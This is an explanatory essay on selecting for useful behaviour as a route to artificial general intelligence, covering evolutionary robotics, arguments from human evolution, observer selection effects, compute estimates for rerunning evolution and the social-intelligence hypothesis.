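# Selecting for useful behaviour as a route to general intelligence

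## What the strategy proposes and where it came from

Selecting for useful behaviour is a proposed route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle roughly as wide a range of tasks as people can. Researchers who take this route place a learning system in a world, set it tasks, keep or strengthen whatever performs well, and repeat. They hope that modelling, inference and planning will appear inside the system because a system that does these things performs better. The precedent is the human mind, which no one designed. The main alternatives are to work out how thinking works and program its parts by hand, or to train a system on large amounts of human text, which is how today's most capable AI models begin.

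The proposal rests on three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold. The first is that some of the tasks our ancestors faced, such as dealing with one another and anticipating a changing world, rewarded better thinking, and that designers can build tasks of that kind. Designers could, however, choose the wrong tasks. The second is that selecting systems purely for success will produce systems that think, because thinking helps. But the search could instead find a shortcut that scores just as well. The third is that this thinking will be general enough to work on tasks quite unlike those that produced it. But systems could develop real inference and planning that work only in the training world.

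Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed a bold version of the strategy in 2021, arguing that maximising even a simple reward in a complex enough environment may be enough for general intelligence to emerge. The main objection in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, holds even if they are right. Some reward could produce an intelligent agent without anyone being able to write that reward down, and an agent that maximises a single number may behave in ways its designers did not predict.

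### One task, handled both ways

Suppose a simulated animal has to live off scattered bushes that take several days to regrow, and a rival eats from them too. A designer who specifies cognition directly would write a map of the bushes, a timer for each one, a routine that predicts where the rival will go, and a planner that uses these to choose a route. Anyone can inspect the parts and trace a failure to one of them. But they reflect the designer's opinion of what the task requires, which may be wrong.

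A designer who selects for behaviour writes none of this, and instead gives the animal an adjustable network, lets it loose and counts the food it eats. Variants that eat more become the starting point for the next round. After many rounds, an animal may return to each bush about when it regrows and avoid bushes the rival has just stripped.

The food count measures behaviour (what the animal does), not the cognition (internal processes) that produced it. The network may contain something like a map and a timer, or it may steer the animal along a fixed route that happens to suit this landscape. Moving the bushes would help to tell which, since an animal following a fixed route would keep visiting the places where they used to be.

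Giving up a design that people can understand is a real drawback, and the argument for accepting it is that human designers have limits. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that designing a robot's control system by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as complexity increases. Jeff Clune, who researches evolutionary methods, says in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* that most of the field designs the building blocks of an intelligent machine by hand, and that it is unclear how anyone would fit them together into a general intelligence. He would rather have algorithms design both the networks and the environments in which they learn.

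### How selection works

Such a set-up is usually described in terms of an agent and an environment. The environment is everything the agent deals with, including its tasks, other agents and feedback. The agent receives observations from it and responds with actions. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter add a reward signal, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. They point out that the agent can't collect much reward without learning something about its environment's structure.

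Selection by mutation is the method closest to biology. It is usually applied to a neural network, a set of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The researcher starts with random weights, makes copies with small random changes, tests each copy on the task, keeps the best and repeats. Gradient descent replaces the random changes with calculated ones. The training program computes how a slight change to each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. This still counts as selection in the broad sense because it strengthens what performs well without specifying how the network should work inside.

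Of the two methods, mutation needs more computation. Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Quanta Magazine that this is among its biggest drawbacks, since random changes can make a network worse before they make it better. Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, describes two offsetting advantages. A population can carry a neutral or even harmful mutation that proves useful later, and mutation also works on things that have no gradient to follow, such as the shape of a robot's body.

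Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions more likely when they lead to reward. Hahm explains that an evolutionary algorithm records only how much reward a system collected, while a reinforcement learning algorithm also tracks what the system did and tries to work out which actions led to the reward. Many current systems combine reinforcement learning with gradient descent, using reward to determine which actions to encourage and gradient descent to change the network.

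Choosing what to select for is harder than it looks. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for simulated wheeled robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that got nearest to the exit in a straight line, a robot solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the population kept evolving towards dead ends close to the exit. When they ignored the exit and selected the robots that behaved least like the others, a robot solved it in 39 of 40. A maze is a favourable case for this method, but the result still shows that rewarding visible progress towards a goal can be a poor way of reaching it.

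Selection can also produce a learner instead of a finished skill. The slow search that shapes the learner is the outer loop, and the learning it does during its lifetime is the inner loop. In animals, the outer loop is evolution and the inner loop is learning from individual experience. Doya and Taniguchi (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, observe that humans have about 30,000 genes, far fewer than the brain has neurons or connections. They conclude that most of what a brain stores comes from the environment, while the genes provide efficient machinery for acquiring it.

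Experiments with small robots called Cyber Rodents combined both loops in one system. The robots could recharge from battery packs and exchange software by infrared. In the inner loop, each robot learned to forage and mate by reinforcement learning. The outer loop ran in simulation for 40 generations. Selection favoured robots with fuller batteries and shaped their inherited settings, including the reward functions they learned from. Distinct rewards evolved for the sight of a battery and the sight of another robot. Some colonies split into foragers, which mated only when fully charged, and trackers, which mated often even on a low battery. The experimenters had supplied the learning algorithm and the separate controllers for foraging and mating, so evolution tuned a learner that people had largely designed.

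Transfer means improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Quanta Magazine gives a small example from POET, a program that evolves two-legged walkers together with obstacle courses for them. One walker had learned to cross flat ground dragging a knee. It was then moved to a course with short stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to the flat course, it finished much faster than before. Both courses called for walking, and general intelligence would need transfer between tasks that are much less alike.

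### Whether human intelligence is general

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes artificial general intelligence as AI that does about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has something that humans also have. He concedes that nobody knows how to define that something precisely. A later survey, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), also covers definitions that emphasise adaptation, in the sense of making the best use of limited knowledge and resources, whether or not the agent succeeds.

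General intelligence here means the ability to perform well, or learn to, across a wide range of tasks unlike those used for selection, because the strategy selects on one set of tasks to get good performance on others. A high average score over many tests would not establish this ability. Doya and Taniguchi warn that the best performer on such tests may be just a collection of specialists with a switch between them.

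The strategy has a weaker precedent if humans are not general in this sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that they are not. In the paper's view, evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and people mistake the result for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The paper cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write, which suggests to Goldfeder and colleagues that humans as a species are bad at chess.

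Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (the idealised computer that can run any program), because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains have this property. They add that it would settle little even if brains did, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

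The critics have the stronger argument about universality, but the strategy never needed universality. Chess is also a poor example for their case. Evolution did not select people for chess, yet a brain it shaped for other purposes can learn the game, along with algebra and plumbing, while a chess engine can do nothing else. The engine shows that people are limited in how well they can play chess, not that they can learn only a narrow range of things. The critics may still be right that everything people can learn is closer to the ancestral tasks than it seems to the people learning it.

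The same paper also argues that selection tends to favour organisms suited to local conditions over those that are passably good everywhere, because improvement in one niche often worsens performance elsewhere. If that holds for artificial systems, selection for useful behaviour will produce specialists by default, and designers will have to make breadth an advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal and aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important, measured by how fast they adapt to new tasks. This goal is close to the definition above. Their methods differ more from the strategy described here, since they favour learning to predict data and building world models, which are internal information that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

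### From the child machine to artificial life

Alan Turing came to the idea by estimating how long it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty workers might finish in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. He thought a quicker method desirable and suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it, hoping that a child's brain contains little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets".

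Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. In later terms, the search over child machines is an outer loop and the education of each machine is an inner loop.

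Turing also saw a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given, so a child learning a poem this way would have to be punished many times. He therefore wanted a language for giving orders as well. The limit is less severe for an agent in a rich environment, which observes much besides its reward, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent can learn much from reward alone. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

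For the next few decades most AI researchers wrote explicit symbols and rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this approach in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. As Jordanous (2020) recounts in a retrospective of the same name, Brooks wanted to remove explicit representations and specially engineered environments from robotics. Inspired by evolution, he proposed layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently of each other. One layer might keep a robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. Robots built this way moved around ordinary offices, and one of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. Brooks and his colleagues followed evolution in starting with simple abilities, but they designed the layers by hand instead of using selection. The robots also worked without a central internal model, which is a difficulty for the view that useful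 behaviour brings internal models with it.

Stewart Wilson also used simple creatures, but let them adapt. In the mid-1980s he coined the word "animat" for an artificial animal, and his first one lived in a two-dimensional world made of text, where he measured how long it took to find food. By 1991 he had a research programme in which researchers would put animats into progressively harder environments, guided by a theory that ranked environments by difficulty, and so work up from simple creatures towards intelligence. Hahm, who works in this tradition, reports that Wilson criticised standard AI for modelling isolated human skills and ignoring that real creatures have bodies, senses and needs.

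Two projects in 1994 took animats into three dimensions. Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together. The creatures moved in strikingly natural ways, but they did nothing else, and each was simulated alone or with at most one other creature. Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld simulated an ecosystem with vision, learning, sexual reproduction and natural selection. Its animals lived on a flat plane and could not look up or down, and each time-step of the original simulation took 13 seconds.

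In the late 1990s, Channon and Damper argued in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* that we do not understand intelligence well enough to program it, so we need systems that outperform the specifications we give them. They rejected fitness scores because artificial selection can select only for what the experimenter has specified. Novelty, they argued, has to come from natural selection in an environment that also keeps evolving, and other agents are the obvious candidates for the evolving part.

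Their world, Geb, was a 20 by 20 grid of squares whose edges joined up. Each agent could turn, move forward, try to reproduce with the agent in front, or kill it. Geb had no score and no rule for removing agents. An agent disappeared when another killed it or when a newborn took its square. The first agents had three-neuron networks that made them do nothing except reproduce. Agents did not learn during their lives, so any new behaviour had to evolve. For the first ten or twenty thousand time-steps, crude strategies prevailed, such as always moving forward and killing. Then, in every run, one species took over whose members turned in tight circles while fighting and mating, each using its neighbours' signals to keep itself going. Later, "rebels" appeared that could turn to face these circling agents and hold that direction while trying to kill and reproduce.

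Channon and Damper called this "(very) rudimentary social intelligence", and the qualifier is fair. They showed that one species' behaviour can create a selective pressure that another species then overcomes, without anyone specifying the pressure or the response. Population counts suggested that further species followed, but Channon and Damper could not tell whether anything new was still emerging because the evolved networks were so hard to interpret. They also saw that the fixed list of actions limited what could evolve.

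Work in this tradition continues on a small scale. Doya and Taniguchi proposed in 2019 that agents should first become able to survive and reproduce, and only then learn tasks that people want done. They admitted that this might look like a daydream, but argued that engineers can start from designs already known to work and copy learned behaviour between machines, as animals cannot. Hahm evolved animats with several kinds of body and controller for two tasks, eating and reproducing. In the best configuration, they sustained nearly half of their population without outside support. A world of blocks that they could alter was harder for them than the usual flat plane. These results are far from general intelligence, but they are only weak evidence against the strategy, because none of these worlds was nearly as varied as the one in which human minds evolved.

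## What human evolution does and does not show

Human evolution proves that selection can produce a general mind. Evolution selected animals for leaving offspring, with no foresight and no aim of producing thinkers, yet it led to people who can do algebra. Supporters of selecting for useful behaviour rely heavily on this case, the approach's one natural success. They argue that designers, who can aim at intelligence directly, should be able to produce it too, and faster. It is much less clear that selection usually produces general minds, or that anyone could gather the resources to repeat the process.

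### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short version of the argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can build human-level AI before long.
3. So people will build human-level AI before long, unless something stops them.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines would count as something stopping them. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or planning, so people, who have both, should be much quicker. He considers the objection that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In response, he rewords both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The second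 premise then becomes easier to accept, and anyone who suspects luck has to reject the first one instead. This clarifies the dispute without settling it, because the first premise now adds a claim about the odds to what was a plain fact of biology.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give the claim about the odds a premise of its own, the second in this list:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
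2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extraordinarily hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They call this the argument from problem difficulty. It leaves the method open, so it should encourage someone writing a mind by hand as much as someone evolving one. Their other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is the purest form of selecting for useful behaviour. It replaces premises 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be able to carry out as much selection as the whole of animal evolution did, and on a human timescale.

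Premise 1 is enough to show that selection can produce general intelligence. Concluding that a rerun would probably work also requires premise 2, and concluding that anyone could pay for it requires the claim about hardware.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. But people watched birds for thousands of years before they could build an aeroplane, so a natural example is little evidence of how soon engineers will match it. Shulman and Bostrom add that premise 3 needs support from outside the argument, such as confidence in human problem-solving. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evidence from evolution to expect engineers to succeed.

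### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Premise 2 seems safe because human intelligence did evolve, so its evolution can hardly have been very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom test the premise by comparing two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligent beings evolve on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

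Intelligent beings who look into their past will find that evolution produced their ancestors, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Many planets would have such beings if it is easy, and almost none would if it is hard.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The discovery that evolution produced us has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, given that someone exists to make it, so it does not change their relative odds. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in worlds that contain observers. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners cannot infer the odds of winning from them, because every interviewee holds a winning ticket whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

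The effect also means that human evolution cannot refute what Richard Ngo calls the hard paths hypothesis, the view that training easily produces general intelligence only in rare environments.

The condition "given that someone is there to look" matters because philosophers disagree about whether our existence is itself evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Those who think it is argue that a universe where intelligence evolves easily would contain far more people like us.

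### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

The self-sampling assumption is the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you take yourself to belong to, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence, other things being equal, for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

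Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, heads and tails were equally likely before you saw the number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), which is 100/101, or about 99%.

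Under the self-indication assumption, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people it would create in your position. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the door. Seeing a low number favours heads by the same factor of 100, so the two factors cancel, leaving even odds.

The self-sampling assumption supports the sceptic's view when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are, so our own origin is no evidence about the odds. The answer can depend on the choice of reference class, and the assumption does not specify which class is right. In the coin toss, for instance, heads and tails would be equally likely if the class contained only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms.

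The self-indication assumption gives the opposite result. Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so if we start from even odds, it becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Even if biologists then found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Non-hard Intelligence would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ times as likely.

Two observations weaken this a little. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the galaxy around us looks empty. If intelligence always arose quickly and spread between stars, fewer civilisations would see what we see. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not almost impossible.

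This rule is hard to trust because it can outweigh nearly any biological discovery. More strangely, it requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this consequence. For everyone else, the mere fact that humans evolved can't support premise 2, so support has to come from evidence that observers were not bound to find.

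### What crows, octopuses and elephants add

Any observers who evolved will find that whatever their evolution required happened at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find that it also happened in another branch of life. Evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, therefore avoids the selection effect.

Several animals provide such evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The human line split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago. Without prior training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows also deceive one another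 to protect hidden food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

Evolution has gone from nerves like a worm's to a brain like a crow's in several separate lines. If this had needed extraordinary luck, we would expect to see it only in our own line, so the repetition is strong evidence against a near-impossible barrier between the two. This is relevant to selection in computers because a designer who starts from an artificial neural network has skipped the origin of life and the cell and is working on roughly this part of the problem.

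This evidence is incomplete, however, because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. The lucky accident could have been the origin of nervous systems, or some obscure feature of that ancestor which made later brains easy to extend. Eyes show how this could happen. Eyes in every lineage rely on light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had, even though they look like a textbook case of repeated invention.

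No second species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. That isn't strong evidence that the step is hard, though, because the first species to take it may usually prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many species extinct.

An animal can also behave cleverly through mechanisms that cannot be developed into greater intelligence. Octopus intelligence could be as much of a dead end as a chess engine's skill. In lecture slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman narrows the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step up from crows and chimpanzees is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend and we observe this only because we could not have evolved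 otherwise. Evidence from animal intelligence cannot settle which of these is true.

### What the timing adds

Dates in the fossil record offer another way around the selection effect, though they support two different conclusions. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which is on the same scale as the whole period for which the planet can support life. He took that period to be about 10 billion years, while more recent estimates make it perhaps 5.5 billion. Biology gives no reason for the two times to be similar. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, our late arrival would be odd. If it typically took about as long as a planet stays habitable, the similarity would be a coincidence. The remaining option is that it typically takes far longer than planets stay habitable, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence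 and ours is an exception.

The same reasoning, however, limits how many hard steps our history can contain. A hard step is one that would take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. If a planet must pass *n* such steps in order, its chance of finishing by time *t* grows in proportion to *tⁿ*. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*. With 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years still to come, *t*/*T* is 0.8. For seven hard steps the fraction is 0.8⁷, or 21%, which is the figure the economist Robin Hanson obtained. For 20 steps it would be about 1%, and for 100 steps about two in ten billion, so we finished too early for our history to plausibly contain hundreds of hard steps.

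The method can't show how hard any single step was. Hanson explains this with an example in which people have one hour to pick several locks and we hear only about those who succeed. In every success we hear about, each lock took a fraction of an hour, whether it would take ten hours or a million years on average. A single hard step could therefore make intelligence as rare as Hard Intelligence supposes.

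Still, Shulman and Bostrom say the model allows high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. They also say that intelligence could be rare for a reason the dates would not reveal. On most planets, evolution might quickly produce a type of nervous system that cannot be extended and that fills every niche.

Together, the evidence from animals and the dates makes premise 2 more likely, mainly for the period after nervous systems appeared. Shulman and Bostrom describe the result under the self-sampling assumption as mixed, with perhaps moderate support, which seems right. The evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but everything we observe is still consistent with our evolution having depended on one very lucky step at the right point.

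### What it would cost to run evolution again

If premise 2 is true, the direct way to use it would be to simulate enough evolution for intelligence to appear again, which raises the question of how much computation evolution used. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in 2020, as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and made six guesses at the computation that went into "training" it. The largest covers every animal brain since the first neurons.

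She measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Her inputs were:

- Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- At any moment, about 10²¹ of our ancestors or creatures like them were alive.
- The average one was tiny, with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed about 10⁴ operations a second.

Multiplying the last two gives 10²⁵ operations a second across the whole population, or about 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra said she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on her forecast, gives the total as 10⁴⁵, but her inputs multiply to about 10⁴¹, which is also the total she gave.

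Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier. They counted neurons instead of animals, estimated that about 10²⁵ were alive at once, and calculated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of them in one year. They got between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be. The low end appears to be a slip, since their simplest neuron model, at about one operation a second, gives 10³⁴. With that correction, the total over the year is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure is close to the low end of this range.

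In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may have taken place since. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg follows Epoch AI's database and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models can change. A tenfold error would matter little here, because 10⁴¹ operations is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure.

The number of years needed to close that gap is log(2 × 10¹⁴) divided by the log of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, with a range of 18 to 24. Astral Codex Ten reports growth of 3.6 times a year, based on Epoch's data and companies' plans. Counting better algorithms as extra computation raises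 this to 10.7 times a year. Shulman and Bostrom used a much slower rate, a tenfold rise every 6.7 years, because they considered only improvements in ordinary computers.

The table gives the years for Cotra's total and for two others. The highest is for Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation. The lowest covers only the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. It assumes 10 million individuals alive at a time and 10¹⁵ operations a second for each brain, or about 2 × 10³⁶ operations in total. Designers could use that shortcut only if they already had a system equal to an ape's brain.

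| Growth in computation per year | Years to 2 × 10³⁶ | Years to 10⁴¹ | Years to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (Shulman and Bostrom, computer power alone) | 64 | 96 | 166 |
| 3.6 times (Astral Codex Ten) | 17 | 26 | 45 |
| 5 times (Epoch AI) | 14 | 20 | 35 |
| 10.7 times (Astral Codex Ten, including better algorithms) | 9 | 14 | 24 |

The lower rows are optimistic. The 10.7 figure includes progress in training today's frontier models, and evolutionary search may not improve at the same pace. The fivefold growth rate also depends on companies spending more on each run and training for longer, which can't continue for decades. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI would probably have had to use about half its chips for three months to do one. On the same schedule,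 10⁴¹ operations would take 2 × 10¹⁹ of the same chips, more than two billion for every person alive. If spending levelled off and only the hardware kept improving, the first row would be the better guide, and a full rerun would be about a century away.

### Why the estimate could be far too high

Counting every operation in every brain assumes that they all helped produce intelligence, but most probably didn't. Much of natural selection went into traits such as resistance to parasites, as immune systems and parasites evolved against each other. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it didn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. An engineer could avoid both kinds of waste fairly easily.

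In nature, selection often worked against intelligence too. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Designers can remove the disadvantages of a bigger brain and lengthen lives. They can also set a series of gradually harder tests and rescue a population stuck on a poor design. Shulman and Bostrom think such measures could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they find no basis for saying whether that means 5, 10 or 25.

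The answer depends on where in that range the saving falls. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10³⁶, still two billion times the size of Grok 4's training run. Saving 15 would reduce it to 10²⁶, which is less computation than Grok 4 used. Cotra put only about a 10% chance on human-level or similarly transformative AI needing more computation than evolution used, given the methods of 2020. But the less compute-intensive routes she had in mind include engineers designing more of the learning algorithm themselves, which is a different strategy from letting selection find it.

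### Why it could be far too low

Cotra's total covers the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. The real world supplied evolution with physics, weather, predators and food, while a simulation has to compute whatever its creatures can touch or see. If designers used as much computation for the world as for the brains, the world would get 10²⁵ operations a second. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is some 20 billion operations a second for each square metre. This might be enough to simulate solid objects and passable scenery, but certainly not the chemistry of soil or the insides of cells.

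Using robots in the real world would not avoid the problem either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that robots can't run faster than real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years. They doubt that intelligence needs such a realistic environment. They argue that an artificial world built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds such as games and symbolic mathematics.

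Accounting for luck could add far more computation than simulating the environment. The 10⁴¹ figure covers one attempt on one planet, and premise 2 justifies counting only one. If one planet in a million succeeds, the expected total rises to 10⁴⁷ operations, and under Hard Intelligence no computer could ever perform the number required. Supporters therefore can't treat the computation done by evolution as a safe upper limit until they address the observer selection effect.

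Shortcuts that reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution also make the rerun less convincing. Copying evolution is appealing because it produced general intelligence once, even though nobody fully understands why. Each shortcut, whether a simpler world, smaller populations or more direct tests of intelligence, makes the process less like the original and might remove something essential. To know what they can safely leave out, designers would need to know which features of our ancestors' lives led to general thinking.

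## Which pressures shaped human cognition

Biologists disagree about which part of our ancestors' lives led to general thinking. Some credit life among rivals and allies, and others credit the search for food. Supporters of a "cognitive niche" credit the ability to work out new ways to exploit plants and animals, while cultural theorists credit learning from other people. The answer affects what kind of world a designer should build, such as one full of rivals or one full of scattered fruit. It also affects how far the resulting skills should transfer, because each account gives a different reason why a mind shaped for one purpose would work for others.

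### Outwitting one another

Humphrey (1976) noted in *The social function of intellect* that apes reason impressively in laboratory tests, but he knew of no wild ape that had used its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and little to do. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying. Humphrey argued that an ape's practical problems mostly require knowledge, so they can't explain why apes evolved the ability to reason.

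Humphrey's explanation was that apes need intelligence to deal with other apes. An ape benefits from its group, where the young can learn from older animals in safety, but it also competes with the other members for food and mates. To do well, it has to outmanoeuvre them without breaking up the group. It must use ambiguous evidence, which changes with its own actions, to predict rivals that are trying to predict it. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a player looks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies.

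Outwitting a rival also gets harder as chimpanzees become cleverer, whereas raiding a termite mound does not. If social success leads to more offspring, any heritable gain in cunning will spread, and every animal will then face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to stop when social disputes took up more time than the animals could spare. The idea's best-known name comes from Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. Researchers hope to set off similar arms races between artificial agents.

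Humphrey thought that people apply social thinking to everything else. They try to bargain with the weather through prayer, and gamblers keep betting on red as if the wheel could be persuaded. But some things do respond, as plants do to a gardener, and he suggested that farming and chemistry may have begun as lucky misuses of social intelligence. Such misuse is a weak basis for general intelligence, since it fails whenever the problem doesn't respond. A better reason to expect social intelligence to transfer to other problems is that planning several steps ahead is useful whether or not the obstacle is another animal.

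Humphrey admitted that his evidence was largely anecdotal. Wolves seemed to have complex societies without the intelligence to match, and orang-utans the reverse. He proposed testing animals with a "social robot", a machine whose behaviour would change in response to theirs. If he was right, this test of social skill would also measure general reasoning.

### Group size and the neocortex

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested the social account quantitatively in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He found that group size rose with the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in primates. The ecological variables he tried showed no such relationship with the neocortex. He proposed that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of at once.

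Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the equation, which he fitted to 36 genera (groups of closely related species):

log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log *C*

Here *N* is the average group size and *C* is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The equation accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. Humans have a *C* of about 4.1, roughly 50% higher than the next-highest primate's, which gives a group size of 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the claim that people can maintain about 150 relationships. The 95% confidence range is wide, from 100 to 231, because the human *C* is well outside the range of the data used to fit the equation.

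Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size. In nine traditional societies with accurate counts, villages and clans averaged 148 people. The match is less impressive because he was looking for any level of grouping that fitted, and the levels varied widely in size. Overnight camps averaged 38 people and tribes 1,155.

In *‘Dunbar’s number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind tested whether the number has statistical support. Replying on Social Science Space, Dunbar accused them of an elementary error in their choice of regression, the method for fitting a line to scattered points. He also cited more than a dozen brain-imaging studies in which people and monkeys with larger social networks had a larger default mode network, a brain circuit he says manages relationships.

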